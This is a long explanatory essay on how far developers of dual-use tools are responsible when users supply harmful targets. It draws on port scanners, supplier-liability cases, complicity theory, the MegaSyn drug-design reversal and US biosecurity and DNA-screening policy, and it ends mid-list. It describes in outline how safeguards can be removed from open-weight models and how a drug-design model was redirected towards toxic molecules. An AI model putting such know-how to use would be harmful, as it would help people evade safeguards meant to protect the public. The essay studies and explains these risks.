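# The responsibility of developers when harmful targets are supplied only at the time of use

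## How a harmless component becomes harmful when it is called

A component is software, hardware or an online service that a developer makes for others to use for many purposes. It does little until someone runs it, and the person who runs it supplies the details: a phone number, a photograph, a network address, a DNA sequence. Programmers say that the user *calls* the component and passes it *parameters*. The *target* is the particular person, system or object that a parameter singles out. Some components do no harm with one target and serious harm with another, and the developer doesn't choose the target. Telephone companies and sellers of ordinary goods faced the question of what they owe in such cases, and to whom, long before the makers of artificial intelligence (AI) did.

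In AI, "parameter" is also often used for the learned numbers inside a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses it that way when it defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. From here on, "weights" refers to those numbers and "parameter" always means an input.

### One function, two addresses

The short function below takes a network address, finds which programs on that machine accept outside connections, and lists those whose versions have known flaws.

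```
def check(address):
    programs = find_listening_programs(address)
    return [p for p in programs if p.version in KNOWN_FLAWS]

check("192.0.2.10")      # the caller's own server
check("198.51.100.7")    # a stranger's server
```

The owner learns from the first call that the mail program is two years out of date and updates it. The second call runs the same code and produces the same kind of list about somebody else's machine. An intruder would want that list before breaking in.

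Real tools of this kind are common. Nmap, a free program, scans networks for open ports, the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections. Nmap's *Legal Issues*, a guide by the program's author, estimates that probably 90% or more of scanning is uncontroversial and says the trouble comes from scans of other people's networks. Even there, permission matters more than ownership. The project lets any stranger scan one of its machines, scanme.nmap.org, up to a dozen times a day, though nobody may try to break into it. Shadowserver's *Is scanning legal?* describes a different exception. The non-profit scans every address on the older and still standard part of the internet daily, without asking, so that it can warn subscribing network owners about weaknesses. A stranger's address in the parameter is therefore only weak evidence of harm. Whether the caller has permission, or at least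 a good reason, would settle the matter, but neither the code nor the parameter shows this.

The law is unsettled even for the person who runs a port scan. Hrle, Milad and colleagues call port scanning a dual-use technique that has been in a legal grey area since it became common. According to Nmap, Scott Moulton, a consultant to a Georgia county's emergency-call system, was arrested after scanning a competitor's server in 1999. A federal court held that the scan broke neither state nor federal computer law, and the criminal charges later collapsed, but his legal bills reached six figures. A Finnish court convicted a 17-year-old of attempted intrusion for scanning a bank. In both countries, the authorities pursued the person who ran the scan.

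### Build time, release time and call time

When the developer writes the function, neither address is known, but the developer knows what the function does and can guess who will want it, including attackers. The developer also has complete control over the code at this stage and can take many precautions without knowing the target. For example, Nmap slows down when it detects that a network is dropping data, and its random-scan mode, which once ran indefinitely, now requires the user to specify a number of machines. Nmap also offers decoys and forged source addresses, which make the person scanning harder to find. Developers choose to include these features at build time too, and the features help both careful testers and intruders. Few outsiders other than an employer, a funder or a research institution can intervene this early.

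At release time the component passes to other people, and what the developer learns about them depends on how it is released. A company that sells the scanner under contract can ask buyers who they are. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), a study based on interviews with 27 AI engineers, a technical lead who built virtual-reality services for defence clients said that his firm would always apply some "customer qualification" before a sale. A developer who posts the code on a public site learns nothing about the people who download it. Both can still decide what to leave out, what the instructions encourage, and whether to release the component at all. At this stage a government may also require an export licence, and a second developer may build the function into a product and remove its limits.

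The user chooses the address and supplies it only when calling the function. If the function runs on the user's own computer, the developer cannot see the address and can only publish a new version, which the user may ignore. The owner of the scanned machine and the user's internet provider are better placed to act. The owner can notice the scan, repair the flaw and complain to the provider, which can trace the account and close it. According to Nmap, such complaints are much more common than court cases.

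### Hosted access and released code

Developers have more control when they keep the function on their own servers and users send it addresses over the internet. With this hosted access, every call passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can see the address and the account that sent it, keep a record, refuse the call, or close the account.

A developer who publishes a component gives up those powers. Once weights are public, Tse and colleagues write, developers can no longer monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace a misuse to its source. Release also cannot be undone, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. Built-in limits are also easier to remove after release. Suppose the developer adds a list of hospital addresses that the function refuses to scan. The list stays in place on a hosted service, but a user of released code can remove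 it by deleting a line. With open weights, users can remove safeguards through further training, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards in such models as relatively easy to remove. A developer who publishes therefore has real control only until release. Tse and colleagues conclude that tests before an open release should trigger precautions at a lower level of danger than for a closed model.

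A host can see the target and still not know what the call is for. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The same request could begin a repair or an attack. OpenAI has responded by examining the caller. Under its Daybreak programme, it reviews applicants' identity and intended work, then lets approved users run certain models with fewer refusals. They may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass the access on to customers. The last rule closes a gap, because a host ordinarily sees its own customers but not their customers. But the host still depends on callers to be honest about whether they have permission.

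Hosting also has drawbacks. OpenAI concedes that restrictions against misuse have hindered good-faith security work. According to Tse and colleagues, open weights let users keep sensitive data on their own premises, work without a reliable connection, and adapt a model for defence without depending on a few suppliers. Requiring every risky component to stay on its maker's servers would take those benefits away from people who have done nothing wrong.

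### Strict liability, foreseeability, knowledge and purpose

Suppose the stranger's server belongs to a clinic, and the scan crashes it. Such crashes are rare, but old or badly written systems sometimes fail this way. Whether the developer owes the clinic anything depends on how much fault the law requires.

Under strict liability, a developer can be liable without having been careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) contrasts blasting with driving. Someone who blasts with dynamite has a duty not to injure, however much care they take, while a driver has a duty not to injure carelessly. If the law treated publishing a scanner like blasting, the developer would have to pay the clinic if the clinic could prove the necessary causal link. The developer would owe nothing for the call on the user's own server, since it hurt nobody. Product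 law uses strict liability more narrowly. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes it, extends strict liability to the makers of *defective* components and software. Requiring a defect can reverse the results for the two calls. The developer may be liable for the innocent call if a bug wipes a home user's own files, while the clinic has no obvious defect on which to base a claim if the scanner worked as designed.

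Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care, and it depends partly on foreseeability, meaning whether the developer could have expected the harm. The developer could not have foreseen this clinic, but could easily have foreseen that somebody would scan a stranger's fragile machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an economic account on which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. If a speed limit in the code costs $1,000 to add and removes a 1% chance of a $500,000 loss, the expected loss is $5,000, so leaving out the limit is negligent. Making every user prove ownership of every address might cost honest users $50,000 in time and abandoned scans to avoid the same $5,000, so the developer need not do it. Many theorists doubt that reasonable care comes down to this calculation, which ignores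 the fact that the developer saves the $1,000 while the clinic bears the loss.

Knowledge is a stricter standard. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, treats people as knowing a result if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. For an existing fact, awareness of a high probability is enough, unless the person actually believes the contrary. Someone who only published the component has probably never heard of the clinic. A host may have seen the clinic's address, and once the clinic complains, the host knows what that account is doing. If it then serves the account's next call, it does so with knowledge it may have lacked when it served the first. The high-probability rule also covers a host who has strong grounds for suspicion and deliberately avoids opening the logs.

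A developer whose scanner has a million users can be practically certain that some of them will misuse it. If that general awareness counts as knowledge, nearly every developer of a popular tool has it, but if knowledge requires awareness of a particular call, a developer who publishes software almost never does. The penal code's intermediate standard, recklessness, partly resolves this problem. It covers people who consciously disregard a substantial and *unjustifiable* risk, so the tool's usefulness can weigh in the developer's favour.

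Purpose is the highest of these standards. Under the penal code, it means that causing the harm was the person's "conscious object". A developer who wrote the function so that a client could bring down the clinic meets this standard, whether the function was hosted or published, but one who wrote the same three lines for system administrators does not. Because the function is identical in both cases, proof of purpose has to come from messages, advertising or the choice of customers.

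### Three bodies of rules

Dual-use doctrine developed around research and technology that have both legitimate and seriously harmful uses. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* traces the problem to nuclear physicists who valued the knowledge they sought but feared what others would do with it. In the life sciences, according to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, policy concern has moved from dangerous materials and equipment to the research itself. The article quotes a standard statement of the dilemma, which says that researchers face it "because of the potential actions of others". The scanner's developer is in the same position at build time. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* adds a practical duty to consider whether another line of research would bring similar benefits at less risk. American policy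 has recently become stricter. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the federal health-preparedness agency, reports that a policy approved on 20 July 2026 replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research. The new policy denies federal money to the riskiest work where the benefits do not match the risk. It also requires researchers, institutions and funders each to attest, before the work starts, that it falls outside the prohibited categories.

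Catch-all clauses are part of export law, where "dual-use" has the narrower sense of items with both civil and military uses, and they apply at release time. EUR-Lex, the European Union's law portal, explains that exporters need authorisation for everything on a published list. A catch-all clause extends this requirement to unlisted items because of their end use or end user, for example where the buyer intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The same unlisted component can therefore be exported to one customer without a licence but need one for another. Applicants must name the end user, the destination and the end use, so exporters have to find out something about the eventual target before the component leaves.

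Platform liability concerns when the operator of a service or the supplier of a general tool must answer for what its users do. It is largely secondary liability, meaning legal responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's wrong. The law has traditionally been lenient. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe that telephone makers are not held liable for crimes that people organise by phone, and they connect this with foreseeability. The related component parts doctrine, from American product law, makes a supplier liable only if the part was defective, if integrating it into the larger product caused the defect, or if the supplier was substantially involved in the integration. Wang and colleagues think the doctrine fits AI badly, because once someone retrains a model, the original part and the addition can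 no longer be cleanly separated. They also decline to exempt the original providers, who are few and powerful and can still control the systems they release.

### Why neither simple answer works

Holding every toolmaker responsible for every misuse can also stop useful work. Germany and England moved in this direction in 2007 and 2008 with broad rules against "hacking tools", and Nmap's author reports that some developers of security tools shut down their projects or moved them abroad. He has an interest in the matter and gives no count, but it is plausible that, as he says, widely used tools like Nmap face little risk and the burden falls on smaller ones. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) predicts a similar effect in AI, where developers who are held responsible for other people's modifications to their models may forbid all modifications, including useful ones. Many of the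 duties that governments might impose would also be impractical for open models.

The developer of a general tool shares responsibility with the user, because the developer can build in safeguards such as the speed limit and the random-scan setting with less effort than anyone downstream. Many engineers give the other simple answer, that only the user is responsible. The people Widder and Nafus interviewed readily acknowledged harms but regarded dealing with them as someone else's job, usually the next person's along the chain. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer made gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." The interviewees felt that control grew as a component came closer to a particular use, which is partly true, as the three times show.

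Supply chains make the gap wider. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see, usually just past the parties it has contracts with. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. The end user may be no better informed, because suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes to hold the user primarily responsible while giving each supplier a share according to its contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. In the clinic case, the person who typed the address would be primarily responsible, and a host who kept serving the account after the complaint would also bear a large share. A developer who had only published the code would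 be responsible for much less, mainly for leaving out the speed limit.

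## Selling ordinary goods to people who commit crimes

American courts developed much of their law on general suppliers in cases about sugar, morphine and telephone messages. They had to decide whether a seller who knows about a customer's crime takes part in it by making the sale, or whether the prosecution must also show that the seller wanted the crime to succeed.

### Sugar and morphine

*United States v. Falcone* (1940), a U.S. Supreme Court case, involved five men who sold sugar, yeast or cans around Utica, New York, where some of their goods ended up in illegal stills. Prosecutors charged them and 63 other people with conspiracy. Much of the evidence about what the five knew was thin. Two of them sold sugar to grocers, who resold some of it to distillers. One of these two had visited a restaurant that the distillers used, but he went there to collect money for the Red Cross and for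 a monument to Marconi. The evidence against a wholesale grocer named Alberico was stronger, since he had refused a distiller credit, saying the man's business was "too risky".

All five went free on the narrow ground that a conspiracy is an agreement, and people who do not know of an agreement cannot be parties to it. Alberico may have known that his customer ran a still but not that the customer had partners. The prosecutors had not charged the sellers with helping with the distilling itself, and the Court did not say whether that charge would have succeeded.

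Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a company that sold drugs by post from Buffalo. One of its customers, Dr John Tate, practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. By late 1939 Tate was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine.

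Nobody from the company met Tate, but the company had plenty of warning. In 1936 the federal Bureau of Narcotics told it that convicted doctors were buying from it. At the Bureau's request, the company stopped listing lots of 5,000 tablets, but it kept selling lots of 1,000 at a discount. Once, when Tate ordered two quantities on one form, the company sent him the larger one, told him to reorder the rest separately, and attached a red sticker recommending the discounts.

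The Court distinguished morphine from sugar as it would machine guns from hunting rifles. The law restricted morphine because of its capacity for harm, and this affected the proof of both knowledge and intent. Large and growing orders for a restricted product can prove that the seller knows the buyer is breaking the law, whereas such orders for an ordinary product are at most suspicious. Bulk discounts on morphine mainly increase black market sales, without attracting new lawful customers as discounts on sugar do, so a seller who promotes them probably intends the illegal sales. The company also had what the Court called a "stake in the venture", because it earned profits that it knew could come only from Tate's illegal trade.

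Direct Sales argued that it had done its duty by collecting an official order form for every sale. The Court replied that, on this view, a wholesaler could sign a contract to supply an illegal trade as long as the forms were in order. But in a footnote it accepted that a seller may escape a conspiracy charge after casual sales, or even after a long series of sales made with knowledge of the buyer's illegal purpose, if the seller did nothing to stimulate them. Most software, like sugar, is distributed without registration or order forms, so heavy use alone proves little about what its developer knew.

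### The telephone answering service

Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service. According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lauria* (1967), a policewoman signed up, hinting broadly that she was a prostitute, and the office manager assured her that the service was "about as safe as you can get". Lauria later admitted that nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes, and he told the police, "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them." He knew that one of them, who paid for 500 calls a month, was a prostitute because he had used her services himself.

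Knowledge was therefore easy to prove. The court still upheld the dismissal of the conspiracy charge, because the prosecution also had to show that Lauria intended to further the prostitution. Direct evidence would have been enough. In a companion case, the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Roy*, there was evidence that the operator of another answering service had referred a supposed prostitute to a source of business. Where no such evidence exists, the court said, a jury may infer intent from knowledge in three situations:

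- The supplier has a stake in the crime. An English landlord let a room to a known prostitute between 9 p.m. and 2 a.m. at a grossly inflated rent. Nobody showed that Lauria charged prostitutes more than other subscribers.
- The goods or services have no legitimate use. The court's examples include marked cards and a wire service whose racing information was useful only to illegal bookmakers. An answering service is different, since nurses and night-club entertainers also get calls at odd hours. Few programs fit this description either, which is a difficulty for laws against hacking tools.
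- The volume is out of proportion to lawful demand. One buyer may order far more than any lawful business needs, as Tate did, or illegal customers may make up a high proportion of the seller's trade. The prosecution offered no evidence of either against Lauria.

In each situation the supplier gains something from the crime itself. But the court also cited convictions of suppliers with no such interest, including an Englishman who sold oxygen-cutting equipment to someone he knew meant to break into a bank. It concluded that for serious crimes knowledge alone may be enough. An answering service that knowingly kept carrying messages for kidnappers or heroin dealers might be guilty, and so might a petrol seller who knew that the buyer was making firebombs. For misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime that included prostitution, knowledge alone would never be enough. The court left open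 whether it would be enough for every felony.

The court's reasons were partly practical. It reasoned that people have a stronger duty to dissociate themselves from serious crimes than from petty ones, and that making every business police its customers' petty offences would lead to "amateur law enforcement and private officiousness". It suggested that the state could license answering services and revoke the licences of those that tolerated prostitution.

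The rule for serious crimes is sensible, but it doesn't seem to be a rule about inferring purpose. The petrol seller may be just as indifferent to the firebombs as Lauria was to his subscribers' business, but the seller's indifference allows more harm. In effect, the court required suppliers to stop supplying once they know of a grave enough crime, and it described failure to do so as intent.

Federal law gives suppliers more protection. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gun makers for aiding illegal sales to its drug cartels. A unanimous Court accepted that such sales happen and that the makers know it. But the makers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico did not identify the dealers who broke the law. The Court said that an ordinary merchant does not become liable just by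 knowing that some buyers will misuse the goods. The merchant must do something to promote the crime, and failing to supervise dealers is not enough. The suit arose under a statute that shields gun makers, but the Court took its test from the general law of aiding and abetting and used *Direct Sales* as its example of what more a plaintiff must show. A 2026 copyright ruling about an internet provider also addressed the question of knowledge.

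### Knowing assistance in England and Germany

English law has been stricter. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), a weighbridge operator employed by the Board told a lorry driver that his load was over the legal limit, then gave him his ticket and let him drive away. The court upheld the Board's conviction for aiding the driver's offence, even though the offence was minor. Mr Justice Devlin said that a man who sells another man a gun to murder a third is an accessory even if he cares only about the money and is "indifferent whether the third man lives or dies". Oddly, as Devlin noted, the sale alone would not make the seller liable for damages in tort. If Lauria's subscribers had been committing a crime under English law, his admission that he knew about it would have been strong evidence against him.

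In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court restated that an accessory must intend to assist the crime and know the existing facts that make it criminal, but need not want it to happen. The judges gave an arms supplier as a possible example. The prosecution does not have to prove that there was an agreement or that the help made any difference to the outcome. The helper also need not know which crime will be committed. In one case, a member of a Northern Irish paramilitary group guided men in a car to a country inn, knowing they planned some kind of violent attack. It did not matter that he didn't know they would use a bomb.

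But that guide knew which men he was helping. A company with thousands of buyers usually knows only that a few of them are probably criminals, and it is doubtful that this counts as knowing the relevant facts. *Jogee* also cites the case of two solicitors who handled a house sale without knowing that the buyer had already paid the seller £250 above the legal maximum. They were not accessories, because they did not know the fact that made the sale illegal.

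German lawyers call the same problem neutral assistance. The German Criminal Code punishes anyone who intentionally helps another person commit an intentional crime, and in German law someone who recognises a possible result and accepts it can count as intending it. Read literally, these rules could make a taxi driver an accomplice if he suspects that his passenger is on the way to a burglary. Some scholars see no reason to exempt everyday acts. Others, notably Günther Jakobs, argue that a customer's private plan cannot turn an ordinary sale into participation in a crime, even if the seller knows of it.

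Germany's Federal Court of Justice has taken a middle position, close to that of the criminal-law scholar Claus Roxin. In 2000 it applied this position to bank staff who helped customers move money abroad anonymously to evade tax. Help loses its everyday character and becomes punishable if the customer's conduct aims solely at a crime and the helper knows this. A helper who merely thinks misuse is possible is normally not punishable, unless the helper sees so high a risk that carrying on amounts to siding with a customer evidently inclined to crime. The German test does not require an inflated price or unusual volume, but like *Jogee* it depends on what the helper knew about a particular customer.

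### Causing a crime and contributing to it

These rules rest on an older idea about causation. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when one person creates a situation and a second person exploits it through a "free, deliberate, and informed" act, the first person normally has not caused the result. The House of Lords applied this principle strictly in 2007, when it held that a dealer who supplies heroin is never guilty of manslaughter if a fully informed adult freely injects it and dies.

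On this view neither Lauria nor the weighbridge operator caused any crime. They could still be liable as accessories, because that area of law exists largely for people who help without causing. The view is a poor guide for a supplier with thousands of buyers, because it does not distinguish between a seller who has heard one buyer's plan, a seller who has heard nothing, and a firm that ignores many complaints. Hart and Honoré allowed a separate ground of responsibility for people who carelessly give others an opportunity to do harm, such as a decorator who leaves a client's house unlocked. That ground suits the mass supplier better, since it depends on which precautions were reasonable. The philosopher Joel Feinberg went further and argued that the more a voluntary act is to be expected, the less reason there is to say that it breaks the causal chain. On that reasoning, deliberate misuse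 of a popular product does little to break the chain, since some misuse was to be expected.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the humanitarian doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that a person is complicit if they voluntarily contribute to another's wrong and know, or are culpably ignorant, that they are contributing and that the act is wrong. The philosopher Christopher Kutz ties complicity to an intention to take part in a joint action. Lepora and Goodin think this confuses participating with contributing. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door, for example, contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. By the same reasoning, Lauria was complicit in whatever wrong his subscribers did, though he never joined them.

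The threshold is low on purpose. Crossing it means only that a person has "a case to answer", and the answer may be a good one. As Hugo Slim points out in a review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, the authors regard complicity as a matter of degree and sometimes as the best choice in a bad situation. How much blame remains depends on several factors, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, sets out as a formula:

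blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility covers how freely the person acted and what they knew. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero on responsibility, so bears no blame. Badness refers to how bad the main wrong is. Contribution rises if the wrong could not have happened without the help, if the help came close to the harm, and if the help was hard to reverse. In the summary, a researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm counts as a contributor to later abuse, perhaps a blameless one, but consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people count as joint wrongdoers.

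Some invented scores between 0 and 1 show how the formula works for sellers. A petrol seller who knows that one customer plans an arson might score 0.9 for responsibility, 0.8 for badness, 0.5 for contribution and 0 for shared purpose, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. A chain that sells the same petrol to thousands, knowing only that a few may misuse it, might score 0.1 for responsibility and, with the other scores unchanged, 0.04 for each arson. If 50 of its customers commit arson, the scores add up to 2.0, which makes the chain more than five times as blameworthy as the seller who knew. That seems wrong, but so does leaving the scores separate, because a chain with 50 arsons would then be no worse than a chain with one. The formula was made for a single wrong and doesn't specify whether to add the scores.

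The idea of culpable ignorance is more useful here. A mass supplier's blame depends in good part on how easily it could have found out what a customer was doing. The petrol chain cannot reasonably find out which motorist is an arsonist, so its ignorance is innocent. Direct Sales had a signed form for every order and a warning from the Bureau, and could have learned the truth about Tate by adding up his purchases.

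### A telephone-number lookup service

Suppose a company hosts a software interface that returns the name and address of a telephone number's owner. Its 10,000 customer accounts make a million requests a month at one cent each. Couriers use the interface to correct addresses, and banks use it to check for fraud. Some people use it to find former partners who have moved away to escape them.

If 2% of the calls are abusive, that is 20,000 a month, bringing in $200 of the company's $10,000. The California Court of Appeal would find little from which to infer intent. The service has obvious legitimate uses, abusers pay the normal price, and they make up a small part of the business. But the 2% could conceal a different picture:

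- Suppose the company charges a dollar for a special lookup that leaves no trace in its records, and only the abusers buy it. The 20,000 abusive calls now bring in $20,000 and all the others $9,800. Two-thirds of revenue comes from abuse, at a price a hundred times the usual one, so the company has a stake much like the landlord's.
- Suppose instead that ten accounts make all the abusive calls. Each makes 2,000 a month, when the average honest account makes about 98. That is far short of Tate's 300-fold excess, and a large courier might need as many, but the company has reason to ask those ten customers what they are doing.

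If 80% of calls are abusive, those 800,000 calls bring in $8,000 of the $10,000 in revenue. A jury could infer intent from that share of the business alone, if the company knew about it. The 200,000 lawful calls would defeat a claim that the service has no legitimate use, but the prosecution needs only one of the three ways to show intent.

Even then, most of the customers may be honest. If 500 of 10,000 accounts make all the abusive calls, the company can close them and keep serving the other 9,500. Closing them promptly would be good evidence that the company never wanted their business. Offering them a bulk discount would put it in a position close to that of the seller in Direct Sales. If a developer had published the code instead, there would be no sales to count, and the prosecution would have to rely on what the code was good for and how the developer had promoted it.

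The percentages stop mattering once the company learns that a particular caller wants an address in order to kill the person who lives there. If it answers that call, a California court could convict it on that knowledge alone, even if every other call that month was lawful.

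## Dual-use research rules, a drug-design program and DNA orders

The courts judged Lauria and Direct Sales after their customers had broken the law, on evidence about particular buyers. Governments that fund science try to act before anyone has a dangerous result to misuse. In biology, American officials have mostly reviewed experiments before they start, but for synthetic DNA they have asked suppliers to check each order. In 2021, a small American company found that its own drug-design program had an alarming capability that no reviewer of experiments would have examined.

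### A drug-design program run in reverse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to design possible medicines. The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to a conference to discuss how people might misuse such software. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the resulting work as *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, and Ekins, the company's chief executive, has since given more details. The company had never considered misuse, even during its projects on Ebola and nerve toxins, and the four authors call themselves naive.

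The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them using predictions from other models. Normally a molecule gains points if it is likely to act on the disease and loses points if it is likely to be toxic. For the test, the team rewarded predicted toxicity instead and directed the search towards a known nerve agent. In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included several known chemical weapons, which the team identified using public databases, and new molecules that the models predicted would be even more toxic. Urbina told *Scientific American* ("AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons") that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

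The team made none of these molecules and did not examine whether anyone could. The toxicity figures are predictions, and finding nerve agents in the results is less surprising than it sounds because the team had aimed the search at one. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, concludes only that such a program is easy to redirect and then very productive, whether or not any particular molecule is as poisonous as predicted. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) thought the alarm was unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical weapons. That is a fair point about the 40,000 molecules, but the program is still just as easy to redirect.

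The researchers were alarmed. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, they wrote that they had turned an "innocuous generative model" into "a generator of likely deadly molecules", and they called the result a wake-up call for their field. They also thought they had crossed a "grey moral boundary" by going as far as they did. They left the details of the method out of the paper. According to Ekins, Spiez approved the text before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. Publication led to a call from the FBI, interest from the White House and approaches from companies with business ideas. Ekins has since asked whether it should have happened.

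In this test the developer chose the harmful setting itself, but a customer who had the code could do the same, because the property the program rewards is a parameter, like the address in the port scanner. If the company hosted the program and kept the code, it could offer customers only the ordinary scoring. Ekins's ten recommendations for the field include two such controls, waiting lists for access and an interface through which the developer controls how people use a model. These would help less where similar software is already public, as the authors said it was.

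### Reviewing experiments before they start

American policy on dual-use research grew out of a 2004 report by a National Research Council committee, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It is usually called the Fink report, after the committee's chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread. It wanted scientists and their institutions to do most of the reviewing, with advice from a new national board.

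A 2012 policy required US federal agencies to check the research they funded for projects that combined one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with one of seven listed kinds of experiment. A project to make a listed bacterium resistant to treatment needed review, but the same project on an unlisted bacterium did not. Neither did ordinary drug testing on the listed bacterium. A 2014 policy required universities and other institutions to do similar checks using the same two lists. In 2017 the government added separate guidance for work likely to create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and in May 2024 it merged these systems and extended them to more agents.

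On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. Officials then had to decide which projects fitted that description. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, suspended funding for 40 experiments. According to Reason (2025), even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the choice, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed very little risk to the public.

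The July 2026 policy is that replacement. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes it as shifting the focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The policy covers any biological agent and lists seven outcomes, most of them familiar from the Fink report. They include making an agent spread more easily, changing which species it can infect, and bringing back an extinct one. The federal government will not fund an experiment that aims at one of these outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of it, if serious harm to society could follow. A single independent body reviews doubtful cases.

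The system relies heavily on what researchers declare about their own work. The policy text from ASPR allows the review body to audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. A scientist whose work becomes dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to report, and their institutions, can lose federal funding for up to five years. Laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do something equivalent. In early December 2026, the system is still being set up. Institutions have until mid-January to create their own review panels, and the 2025 suspension lasts until agencies have issued guidance and the reviews can begin.

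In ASM (2026), the American Society for Microbiology says the new definitions are so broad that they will hold back work on infectious disease. A list of agents lets a researcher see quickly whether a project needs review, but it can miss a new or altered microbe. A list of outcomes covers that microbe, but somebody has to forecast the result of an experiment, and the 40 suspended grants suggest that officials can do this badly.

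### Why a general program falls outside these rules

Neither the old rules nor the new ones would have applied to the reversed drug-design program, because they cover microbes, other infectious material and toxins from living things, and a synthetic nerve agent is none of these. Federal health grants had helped pay for the company's software, so a lack of federal funding was not the reason.

The 2026 policy would also leave a program that designed viruses mostly unrestricted. It does not prohibit research done purely on computers, even when the research produces designs for new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the United States has listed as a concern. The restrictions start when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in the computing itself, according to Nextgov's *White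 House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

This omission looks large, but adding software to the list would not easily fix it. Reviewers of an experiment can ask what it is likely to do to a particular microbe. Under the 2026 policy, research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and results that are possible but highly unlikely don't count. A general design program has no such outcome when it is built. Its users might run it a million times to look for medicines and once to look for a poison. Chemists can't estimate the chance of that one run, because it depends on who the users are and what they want.

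Ekins nevertheless wants oversight of computer research that could produce dual-use models, with risks and benefits assessed before the work begins. Assessing a deliberate reversal like the one in 2021 would be straightforward. MegaSyn itself would probably have won approval, and rightly, since it was made to find treatments. But if the company had been required to answer a question about misuse, it would have thought about it long before the Swiss invitation arrived, and might have decided earlier who should be able to change the scoring.

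### How a supplier checks a DNA order

A DNA synthesiser builds a strand from a sequence of letters that the customer supplies. The same machine can make part of a yeast gene or part of a deadly virus, and its manufacturer, like the developer of the port scanner, cannot know which it will be. However, many laboratories order their DNA online from specialist companies. These companies receive the sequence before they make anything, so they are in the same position as a developer with hosted access.

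For years suppliers checked orders voluntarily. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first issued guidance in 2010, and the industry turned it into its own standards, which it updated in 2017. The government revised its guidance in 2023. By then, according to Federal Register (2023), laboratories could convert RNA, DNA's chemical relative, into DNA and back, and many had benchtop synthesisers. In 2024 a framework developed under President Biden's executive order on AI made screening a condition of federal research money. President Trump's order of May 2025 called for a revision or replacement, and the White House issued one on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

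NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describe what a supplier must do under the new policy:

1. The supplier sends the sequence to a screener, meaning a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has tested. This applies to every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA.
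2. The screener looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. The supplier verifies who the customer is.
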